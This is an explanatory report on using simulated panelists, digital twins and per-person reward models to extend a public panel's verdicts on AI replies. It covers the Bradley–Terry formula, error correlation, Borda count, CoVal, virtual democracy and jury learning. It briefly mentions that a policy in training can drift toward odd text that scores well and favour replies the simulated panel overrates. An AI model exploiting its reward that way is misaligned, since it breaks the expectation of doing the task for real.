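# Extending a public panel's judgments with simulated panelists and learned models of its members

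## How a panel's recorded verdicts can be used to label new cases

A public panel on AI behaviour is a group of people recruited to represent a wider public and asked how an AI system should respond to particular requests. Companies and researchers convene these panels because many requests have no reply that an expert could certify as correct. Two people who agree on all the facts may still want the system to do different things. A panel's judgments can inform a company's written rules for its models or serve as training data, but training requires far more judgments than a few hundred people can give. Researchers have therefore begun to use panelists' past judgments to predict how the same people would judge cases they haven't seen.

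In an invented example, a panel of 200 people compares pairs of chatbot replies to users' requests. One user says she has decided to cut off contact with her mother and wants help writing the message. In reply A, the chatbot drafts a short, firm message. In reply B, it asks what happened, suggests a few months of distance before anything final, and offers to write the message afterwards if she still wants it. Some panelists choose A because an adult may decide whom she speaks to. Others choose B because the step is hard to undo and the chatbot has only one side of the story. A request and its two replies form a case, and one panelist's choice is a verdict.

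The organiser has 300 such cases. Each panelist judges 40 of them, for a total of 8,000 verdicts, or about 27 per case. If 17 of the 27 panelists who judge the mother case choose A and 10 choose B, the verdict distribution is 63 per cent A and 37 per cent B. A stated rule, such as majority vote, turns this distribution into a single panel outcome, here A.

Real panels often record reasons as well as choices. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave each of them 5 to 20 prompts. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released data from the same study on the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about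 the family's beliefs on being gay. The researchers meant the condensed list of criteria for this prompt to include only compatible ones, but two are in some tension: one is a neutral tone free of personal opinion, and the other is a statement that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones.

### Why the verdicts run short

Suppose a chatbot developer wants 200,000 training labels, each recording which of two replies to a request is better. This is an ordinary number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to capture human preferences for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, while the openly documented model Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs. If a verdict takes three minutes, each of the 200 panelists would need 50 hours to produce the 200,000 labels, and each label would rest on one person's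 opinion. If 27 people judged every case, as in the original exercise, each panelist would need 1,350 hours.

Organisers with a fixed budget have to choose between more cases and more people judging each one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, each of whom judged 20 prompts from a set of 60. That gives about 5,000 choices per prompt, which shows in detail how people disagree on those 60 prompts but gives no direct information about any others. The same team's Community Alignment dataset covers more prompts, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators, but only 2,582 of its prompts have verdicts from ten or more people. In PRISM, an earlier dataset from 1,500 people, only one person judged each prompt. The median participant made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM,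 so the invented figure of 40 is realistic.

OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of rankings of replies to test possible changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, so it had a reasoning model produce them by applying the Spec. Simulating a panel is harder, because the model must predict what particular people would choose rather than work out what a text implies.

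More money would not entirely solve the problem, because some of the replies that need judging do not exist until after the panel meets, when the model being trained writes them.

### Reward models and policies

Developers already have a standard way to stretch a limited stock of verdicts, the reward model. It takes a request and a reply and outputs a single number, the reply's score. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model and then fitting it to recorded comparisons. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

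$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A reward model fitted only to the 27 verdicts on the mother case would set A's score 0.53 above B's, because that difference gives a probability of 0.63, the share of panelists who chose A. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. In practice, the developer fits one set of parameters to all the comparisons, choosing the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Because the same parameters score every reply, the fitted model can also score replies to requests that nobody on the panel has seen.

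The AI model that the developer then trains with these scores goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy writes a reply to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that replies with high scores become more likely, and the cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts. Left to itself, this process can push the policy towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty. For a prompt x and a reply y, Lambert gives an objective that amounts to

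$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it was trained from, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to increase its reward. Other methods train the policy directly on labelled pairs, without a reward model.

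An ordinary reward model thus already extends the panel's 8,000 verdicts to new cases, but it discards information by pooling everybody. A gap of 0.53 could describe 27 people who all lean slightly towards A and would waver if asked again, or 17 who are sure of A and 10 who are sure of B. The difference matters a good deal for a question like the mother's. Pooling also prevents the developer from finding out what the outcome would be if, say, older panelists had their proper weight. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues on such grounds for keeping people's preferences separate until an explicit vote combines them, so that others can inspect and dispute the combination.

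### From recorded verdicts to new labels

In a variant of the mother case, the user adds that her mother is seriously ill. No panelist has judged this version, and the developer wants a label for it. Extending the panel's verdicts to it takes five steps.

1. The organiser records the panel's verdicts and stores each one with an identifier for the person who gave it.
2. The developer builds a simulated panelist for each of the 200 people, either by fitting a model to the verdicts or by giving a language model that person's records.
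3. Each simulated panelist receives the new case and outputs a predicted verdict. Suppose 110 come out for A and 90 for B.
4. A rule combines the predictions. Majority vote gives A. The developer may instead keep the shares, 55 to 45, so that training can treat a close case differently from a lopsided one.
5. The result enters training, as a label on the pair of replies or as a reward for a reply that the policy has just written.

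Over 200,000 cases the simulated panel would output 40 million predicted verdicts, 5,000 for every verdict that a real person gave.

The same methods can fill gaps in the original record. Only 27 of the 200 panelists judged the first version of the mother case, and a different 27 judged the next case, so some differences between the two outcomes may come from who was asked. For data labelling in general, *QuMAB* (2025) proposes fitting a model to each annotator, predicting the labels that the annotator did not give, and taking the majority over real and predicted labels together. In tests that hid between 20 and 40 per cent of the labels, this did better than a vote over the labels that remained. The developer's task is harder, because those tests kept most of the real labels and the case of the ill mother has none.

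Freedman's pipeline comes closest to the whole sequence. It starts from comparisons by many people and derives a reward model for each person. A jury of these models then ranks a set of candidate replies, and a voting rule picks the winner, which goes straight to the user instead of becoming training data. Freedman tried the pipeline on artificial annotators with hand-specified moral outlooks for the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. This demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how well it would predict real people.

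### Two ways to build a simulated panelist

A learned participant model is a simulated panelist whose parameters the developer fits to recorded verdicts. In a common design, all panelists share most of the parameters, and each has a few of their own. The shared parameters convert each reply into a few scores. In the mother case, one score might measure how fully the reply does what the user asked, and another how far it protects a family tie, although fitted scores rarely have such clear meanings. The individual parameters are weights that determine how much each score counts for a given panelist. Because the developer fits the model to all 8,000 verdicts at once, it can predict the verdict of a panelist who never judged a case about estrangement, using what her other verdicts have in common with those of people who did. Freedman's jurors are models of this kind, as are the models in jury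 learning, which lets a developer choose whose predicted verdicts will count. The data must identify individuals for this to work. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes training on person-level answers from training on the response distributions of countries or subgroups, and the latter kind of data cannot show how one panelist differs from others in her group.

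A prompted digital twin leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that person would, and contrasts supplying a person's history in the prompt with training on many people's responses. The history may consist of past verdicts, survey answers or an interview transcript. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) shows a typical prompt, which gives the person's profile or past answers, then the new questions with an instruction to answer as that person, and then the output format. For the invented panel, the prompt would contain one panelist's 40 verdicts followed by the case of the ill mother. Where those verdicts don't cover illness, the language model relies on its general training. The twin can therefore respond to almost any case,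 but its response may be that of a typical person with a similar record rather than the panelist's own.

The families overlap. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes language models that were fine-tuned (trained further on selected data) to stand in for particular people in a group's search for consensus. Such a system produces language as a twin does, but its behaviour depends partly on fitted parameters.

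### Where error can enter

Some errors enter the record before any modelling begins, because a panelist may misread a case or choose differently a month later. The candidate replies also limit what a verdict can reveal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on religious faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, no number of verdicts will reveal the first preference. Similarly, a panelist who thinks the chatbot should propose family mediation can't record that by choosing between A and B if neither reply proposes it.

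Simulating a panel introduces errors of its own. A panelist's forty verdicts may fit several quite different outlooks, which lead to the same verdicts on the cases the panelist saw but different ones on the case of the ill mother. Freedman divides the difference between a simulated jury and the public it represents into estimation error (getting individual jurors wrong), sampling error (having only so many jurors), and staleness (changes in the public since the jurors gave their verdicts). Reducing one of these can increase another. Keeping jurors from earlier years reduces sampling error by making the jury larger, but it increases staleness.

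If the models of individual panelists make unrelated errors, many of these cancel when the predictions are combined in a vote, but errors in a common direction do not. For example, a predicted vote of 110 for A and 90 for B gives the wrong winner if just 11 of the A votes should have been for B. The panelists are unlikely to catch such errors because, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people simulated by these systems generally cannot see or correct the simulations.

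Training the policy can then enlarge an error that looked harmless on the cases used for checking. It favours replies that score well, including any that the simulated panel rates more highly than the real panelists would, so the policy's replies are not a random sample of the kinds the panel judged.

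## What a simulated panel is meant to predict

A developer who puts the case of the ill mother to a simulated panel may want to know what each panelist would choose, how the panel would split, or which reply would win. A simulation can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

For a case with two replies, let v_i be panelist i's verdict, with 1 for A and 0 for B. The individual target is the full list of verdicts, v_1 to v_n. The verdict distribution comes down to one number, the share choosing A:

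$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Under majority vote, the panel outcome is A whenever p is above one half. A simulation that predicts every verdict correctly also has the right share and the right winner, but a simulation can get both of those right while predicting some verdicts wrongly. Suppose ten panelists eventually judge the case of the ill mother and six choose A. The table compares their verdicts with those of two invented simulations.

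| | Real verdicts | Swapped simulation | Unanimous simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelists 1–2 | A | A | A |
| Panelists 3–6 | A | B | A |
| Panelists 7–10 | B | A | A |
| Share for A | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Majority outcome | A | A | A |
| Verdicts predicted correctly | – | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The swapped simulation gets the share exactly right but is wrong about eight out of ten people. The unanimous simulation gets the winner right but misses the share by 40 points. It still matches three times as many individuals as the swapped one because it gives everybody the majority's verdict (a crude variant of the case-average baseline used in tests of simulated panelists). A simulation can therefore score well on individuals and still get the distribution wrong.

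### Which use needs which target

If the developer only wants to label which of two replies is better, predicting the winner is enough, because the label is the same whether A wins by 60 to 40 or by 100 to 0. Some researchers hold artificial representatives to a similar standard, asking only whether a group reaches equivalent outcomes with them.

Training on vote shares instead of winners requires the distribution of votes, and so does treating close cases differently, such as by sending them back to real people. The distribution also matters if the organiser requires two-thirds support for a reply, because the unanimous simulation would pass A even though the real panel would not.

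Individual verdicts matter when the organiser changes how much each panelist counts. Suppose panelists 6 to 10 are the older half of the group. One of them chose A and four chose B, while the swapped simulation has four for A and one for B. If older panelists now get double weight, the real panel prefers B by 8 to 7, but the simulated one prefers A by 10 to 5, even though its overall share was correct before the change. Individual predictions are also the only ones a panelist could check against her own opinion.

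Some procedures need individual predictions even though they publish only a collective result. Virtual democracy, for example, learns stakeholders' preferences, predicts how each would rank the options in a new dilemma, and aggregates the predictions. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to options that a language model writes during the process. The goal is a short slate of statements representing a range of opinion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement is assigned to 20 people. The slate fails if there is a statement that would suit at least 20 people to a certain degree, and each of them was assigned one that suits them less than that. Checking this requires knowing which people like the same statement, not just the overall support for each one, so the procedure asks the language model to predict how much each participant would agree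 with each new statement.

Fish and colleagues tried it on the views of 100 US residents about abortion policy. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the five resulting statements, and 84 said that their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is good evidence that the five statements represent people well, though they could do so even if many of the individual predictions behind them were wrong.

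### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

In the swapped simulation, four errors towards A offset four towards B, so the share is correct. The unanimous simulation has only four errors, but all are towards A, so A's share is too high.

To see how much cancellation to expect, let e_i be the predicted verdict for panelist i minus the real one. The average of these errors is the error in the predicted share. Suppose that, over many cases, each e_i averages zero and has variance s², and that any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

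$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

For 200 simulated panelists with unrelated errors (r = 0), the variance is 0.005s². With r = 0.5 it is 0.5025s², about a hundred times as much. If 70 per cent of the predicted verdicts are right and the errors fall equally on both sides, s² is 0.3, and the typical error in the share is 4 percentage points when r = 0 and 39 points when r = 0.5. Adding panelists shrinks only the second term in the bracket, because errors that the simulated panelists share do not average out. With r = 0.5, even a million panelists would leave a variance of about 0.5s². The formula also assumes that the predictions have no constant lean, such as one towards permissive replies, which would add to the error.

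The same result gives the number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At r = 0.5, the 200 simulated panelists count as about two independent ones. Even at r = 0.1, they count as fewer than ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With the same individual accuracies but independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. All nine models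 were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Superficial differences between judges do little to make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a 2026 study of ten AI judges, judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations between 0.36 and 0.39. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. This is discouraging for simulated panels, whose members usually run on one language model and differ only in a prompt or a few parameters. The comparison isn't perfect, because the judges all answered the same question, while simulated panelists predict different people.

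In a closer parallel from survey research, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to estimate how a population had answered survey questions. It defined a simulator's worth as the number of randomly chosen real respondents whose answers would give the same average squared error. On 961 questions from established surveys, the best of sixteen simulators was worth 23 respondents. The best weighted combination of all sixteen was worth only 25, though it would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. On 250 polls taken after the models were trained, the best simulator was worth 49 respondents and the combination 50. In the invented panel, 27 real people judged each case, so their judgments of a single case are roughly as informative as a very strong simulator.

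Bang and colleagues also had models play sixteen separate personas, but this did not consistently beat asking the same model once for the share of people giving each answer. Simulated panelists fitted to real verdicts use more information, so the finding may not apply to them. Still, an organiser who needs only the distribution should at least try asking for it directly first.

Because of shared error, agreement among simulated panelists is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) compared six simulators with real survey answers from 12 countries and found that 58 per cent of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Averaging the simulators does not remove this shared error, and disagreement between them does not reveal it. About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries.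 The average error was 20 percentage points for a country's share and 17 for a difference between two countries. This suggests that a simulated panel's predicted gap between two groups may deserve somewhat more trust than its predicted level of support in either group.

Of the targets here, the outcome tolerates the most error, but only when the vote is lopsided. If the simulated panelists shared an error of ten points against A, they would still predict the right winner if A's true share were 63 per cent, because they would put it at 53, but not if it were 55, because they would put it at 45.

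### Different panels with identical shares

Many preference datasets do not record who gave which verdict. They keep only the share of people who preferred each reply in a pair, and very different panels can produce the same shares. If six of ten people choose A in each of two cases, anywhere from two to six of them may have chosen A both times.

When a request has three replies, the ambiguity can also affect the outcome. In panel X, five people rank the replies A, B, C and five rank them C, B, A. In panel Y, five rank them B, A, C and five rank them C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is tied 5–5 in both panels. But B is the first choice of five people in panel Y and of nobody in panel X, so a rule that counts first choices treats the two panels differently.

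Anonymous pairwise comparisons do not determine which factions produced them, however many comparisons one collects. This problem is called non-identifiability. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) explains that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same pairwise shares, that is, the same proportion of people preferring one option to the other in each pair. If a method picks out one set of factions as the true one, that choice must come from its assumptions.

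Recording who gave each verdict makes it much easier to learn the mix of views in a population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two replies looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. It adds that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of voter types if preferences have a suitably simple structure. The invented panel is well placed by this standard because it stores 40 verdicts under each person's identifier.

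Choices between replies still don't show how strongly people feel. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that give each reply an average score and a spread representing disagreement. Doubling every average and spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the scale, but adding two coarse ratings of each reply can. Suppose raters say whether a reply is at least acceptable (a value above 0) and whether it is good (a value above 1). If 84 per cent call it acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, the only normal distribution that fits has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took such ratings from other AI models, but an organiser could ask the panel both questions.

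Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors reply to non-identifiability by giving up on the true population. They look for any small set of reward models that reproduces the shares, a property they call pairwise calibration. Each reward model r_j casts a vote of weight w_j for the reply it scores higher, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted share for reply A over reply B is the total weight of the models that score A higher:

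$$\text{predicted share for A} = \sum_{j\,:\,r_j(A) > r_j(B)} w_j$$

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this share and the real one averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of replies. A small set can suffice, for the same reason that a small random sample of voters can. With the true preferences of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the real share. This is never more than 1/(4k), so with twenty-five people the typical error would be at most ten percentage points. However, nobody observes those true preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even when every share is known exactly.

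The researchers therefore built their sets step by step. They fitted one reward model to the recorded shares, fitted the next to the remaining error, adjusted the weights, and repeated this up to eight times. On four datasets, one of which used AI-generated scores instead of human annotators, sets of two to four models predicted the shares on new prompts better than any single model could if it always voted for one side. That benchmark is rather easy to beat, because a model that always votes for one side can only predict 0 or 100 per cent for A. In the first mother case the real share was 63 per cent, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict by setting the right gap between two scores.

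Pairwise calibration is still a sensible goal when the target is the distribution. It does not provide simulated panelists, since no model in the set stands for a person or a known group, so nobody can use the set to give older panelists more weight. As panels X and Y show, a set that is perfectly calibrated on pairs may also be badly wrong about which of three replies most people like best.

### The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

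An organiser who announces majority vote and then fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons may apply a different rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a model ranks replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

Suppose the case of the ill mother has a third reply, C, in which the chatbot declines to discuss family matters. Six of ten panelists rank the replies A, B, C. The other four, who dislike the blunt message most, rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats both B and C by 6 to 4, so it wins under majority rule. Its Borda count, the average of its shares against the other two replies, is 60 per cent. Reply B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70. Reply C gets 40 per cent against A and none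 against B, an average of 20, so B wins by Borda count.

If every pair is equally common, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section to these shares puts B's score about 0.31 above A's and C's about 1.24 below A's. The fitted model predicts the following shares.

| Comparison | Recorded share | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
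| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each reply's average predicted share is right. A's predicted shares of 42 and 78 per cent average 60, which is its Borda count. The proof relies on this match. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score brings no improvement, which is true only when that reply's average predicted share equals its average recorded share, the Borda count. Since a higher score always means a higher average predicted share, the scores must rank the replies in the same order as the Borda counts.

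With only two replies the problem doesn't arise, because the standard fitting method then recovers the majority's side, as *Differential Voting* (2026) notes. Here the presence of C reversed the order of A and B, although nobody changed their mind about either. The choice of candidate replies therefore has a hidden influence on the result. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues points out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of one answer, and that adding near-copies can shift the scores of the others. Labelling also affects the result, because many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before fitting. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a reply wins and puts A first again.

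Borda count has the advantage of favouring replies that few people object to. In the example, B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of four people. An organiser might well prefer that result on a question this personal, but the problem is that nobody decided to use Borda count.

Borda count also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A chatbot trained on the applicants' pooled comparisons learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

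The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every reply. Real reward models score all replies with the same parameters, and the survey reports that under this constraint a model can rank one reply above another even when every annotator preferred the other. Predicting individual verdicts and then counting them avoids the hidden rule, provided that the predictions are accurate enough.

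### CoVal: a panel's values as written criteria

OpenAI's CoVal, released in January 2026, extends a panel's judgments without modelling any panelist. It records what participants wanted from a reply as written criteria and uses these to score replies the participants never saw.

Hitzig and colleagues started with the criteria that participants had rated or written, and used language models to remove entries that were irrelevant, unclear or self-contradictory. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they released in two forms. CoVal-full contains all the remaining criteria, including those that conflict, with an average of 15.4 per prompt. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers reworded the criteria so that all were positive, merged duplicates, and kept up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that were meant to be compatible.

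In CoVal-full, each criterion that a reply satisfies adds to its total the criterion's mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The reply's score is this total divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives extra raters a small and shrinking influence. A criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Participants did not see each other's additions, so a criterion that one person wrote has only that person's rating, and a rating of 10 also contributes 10. In CoVal-core, the score is the fraction of criteria that the reply satisfies. On the prompt about a family's beliefs on being gay, a reply from GPT-5-Thinking met all four criteria and scored 1. A reply from GPT-5-Chat neither encouraged the parent to express unconditional love nor supplied a script, and scored 0.5.

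To test the scores on new replies, the researchers recruited 982 raters for 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 came from the original study and judged only prompts they had seen before, and 297 were new. Each rater ranked three replies per prompt. One was the original study's top-ranked reply. Another was a version of it that a language model had revised in up to three steps, adding a criterion at each step. The third had been revised the same number of times, but only for general helpfulness and clarity.

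When a rater preferred one reply to another, both versions of CoVal gave the preferred reply the higher score slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was true for both groups of raters. The researchers also averaged each reply's position in the raters' rankings to produce one crowd ranking per prompt. CoVal-full ordered 75 per cent of the pairs the same way as the crowd ranking, and CoVal-core 76 per cent.

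The two figures differ because they measure different things. The 60 per cent is agreement with individual verdicts, and CoVal makes the same prediction for every rater, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree. The 75 per cent is agreement with the panel's outcome under one particular rule, the Borda count, which is equivalent to averaging positions. If, for example, raters split 70 to 30 on every pair and CoVal predicts the majority's choice on three pairs out of four, it matches individual verdicts 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 per cent of the time. Even if it predicted the majority's choice on every pair, it would match only 70 per cent of individual verdicts.

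Neither figure measures the distribution. The closest evidence is that raters were more likely to prefer the higher-scoring reply when the gap in scores was large. When the gap was small, the scores predicted raters' preferences little better than chance. The scores therefore give some indication of how lopsided a vote will be, but the researchers did not compare predicted and actual shares for each prompt.

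The 75 per cent figure may also overstate how well the method predicts the crowd's judgments. On the four replies per prompt from the original study, CoVal-full matched the crowd's order on only 61 per cent of pairs and CoVal-core on 58, even though the same participants had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the replies differed. In the later study, one of the three replies had been rewritten to satisfy the criteria, so the test partly shows that people tend to like such rewrites. CoVal's criteria are also specific to particular prompts, so they can score a new reply to the daughter's original request but not a reply to the version in which her mother is ill.

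Written criteria do have an advantage over fitted parameters, because anyone can read them, delete one and see whether the ranking changes. But distilling them loses information in ways the validation figures don't reflect. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants approved of a criterion against adding moral or religious commentary and also of one asking for relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core contains neither. For a prompt about a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, they approved of both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, and CoVal-core again omits both. It also drops the ratings, so a criterion that people cared about intensely counts as much as one they mildly favoured.

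Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. But the two versions ordered about 90 per cent of the reply pairs the same way and matched the crowd ranking almost equally well. A developer who looked only at those results could conclude that nothing of value had been lost, because losing views that seldom win barely changes the outcomes being tested.

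## Reward models learned from the verdicts of individuals and groups

The alternative to CoVal's shared criteria is to fit a separate preference model to each panelist. Researchers built a very large system of this kind several years before ChatGPT.

### Virtual democracy

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors judge dilemmas for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, visitors choose between two outcomes that sacrifice different groups. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million of these choices to fit a preference model to each of 1.3 million visitors. This was the first step of a virtual democracy, in which the models vote on dilemmas that the visitors never saw.

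The researchers described each outcome x with 23 numbers, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as elderly men, female doctors and dogs. Voter i has a weight for each number, and the list of weights is β_i. The model assumes that a voter's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus some random noise, and that the voter picks the outcome with the higher utility. With normally distributed noise, the probability that voter i prefers x to z is

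$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\left(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley–Terry one.

Predicting every voter's ranking for a new dilemma and then applying a voting rule would take too long in a car about to crash. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters in advance and had the system choose the outcome with the highest average utility. They proved that, for the averaged model, nearly every common voting rule would accept this choice. But the averaged model describes a population with one shared set of utilities and random noise around them, so it leaves out the factions that make voting rules such as Borda count and majority vote disagree.

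Averaging panelists' weights can also reverse a vote. Suppose two replies differ by one unit on a single feature, two panelists have a weight of 0.5 on it, and a third has a weight of −2. The first two would probably choose the reply with more of the feature, which would then win 2 to 1. The average weight is −0.33, so the averaged model picks the other reply. In this model, a large weight means that someone chooses consistently, so averaging gives consistent people more say than they would have in an equal vote, which an organiser might want.

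On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 per cent of test dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. These figures measure agreement between models, not agreement with how the 1.3 million people would have voted, which is unknown. The individual models may be inaccurate, because each has 23 weights fitted to about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and only ten features, the fitted models picked the right winner out of five 84.3 per cent of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4 per cent when each had made 100.

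The approach assumes that the listed features capture what voters care about. A visitor to the Moral Machine who thinks the car should spare whoever is most likely to survive cannot express this, because the dilemmas give no probabilities. If an omitted consideration tends to accompany a listed feature, the fitted weight on that feature will include the omitted consideration's effect, and the model will mispredict when one appears without the other. The researchers also acknowledge the opposite problem, that the list includes gender and profession, which perhaps shouldn't count at all in deciding who lives.

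A later application had fewer voters but much better information about each. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue has to decide which organisation receives each food donation. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

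A parallel project on kidney exchange used 289 online workers' comparisons of eight simplified types of patient. It fitted one set of weights for everybody and used them to break ties between plans that matched equally many patients. It had no individual models and no vote, so it is closer to a pooled reward model. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the weights as measures of social benefit. If people favour a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, that doesn't mean treating the young patient is worth nine times as much.

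### Jury learning

Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in a piece of text, so *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had a model learn the relevant features along with people's responses to them. The task was to judge whether social media comments are toxic. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each of 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When any rating of 1 or more counted as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9 per cent of the time.

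The model represents comments and annotators with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it adjusts during training so that similar things get similar lists. A language model trained on tweets produces the content embedding, which represents the comment. Annotators with the same gender, race, politics or other recorded trait share a group embedding for that trait, and each annotator also has a personal embedding that captures how they differ from their groups. A neural network of a type used in recommender systems combines these embeddings to predict the annotator's rating. The content embedding lets the model predict ratings for a comment that nobody has rated, and the group embeddings help it predict ratings by annotators who have rated few comments.

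The user then specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with six women and six men. The system draws 100 such juries, predicts every juror's rating, and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. If there were only three juries, with averages of 0.7, 1.2 and 3.0, the median would be 1.2 and the comment would count as toxic. The median would stay at 1.2 even if the third average were 4.0, so a few badly modelled jurors have little influence. Gordon and colleagues point out that the method is less effective against errors that affect most jurors. The share of juries on each side of the threshold shows how much the verdict depends on which jurors are drawn, but not whether the predictions are right.

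The table gives the average absolute error on the 0–4 scale. The standard classifier makes one prediction per comment, whoever is rating it.

| What the model predicted | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, whole test set | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Individual ratings, jurors on the juries that moderators chose | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Average rating of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

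None of the test comments had appeared in training. The improvement was largest for annotators whose judgments the standard classifier predicted least accurately. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 with the standard classifier to 0.65 with jury learning, and for Asian annotators it fell from 0.83 to 0.62.

The ten-person result gives a rough idea of how far individual errors cancel. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging ten predictions would reduce an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The actual figure of 0.27 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.1, by the formula for the variance of an average. This correlation is much lower than those between AI judges in the previous section, probably in part because the annotators' own inconsistency counts as error here and averages out.

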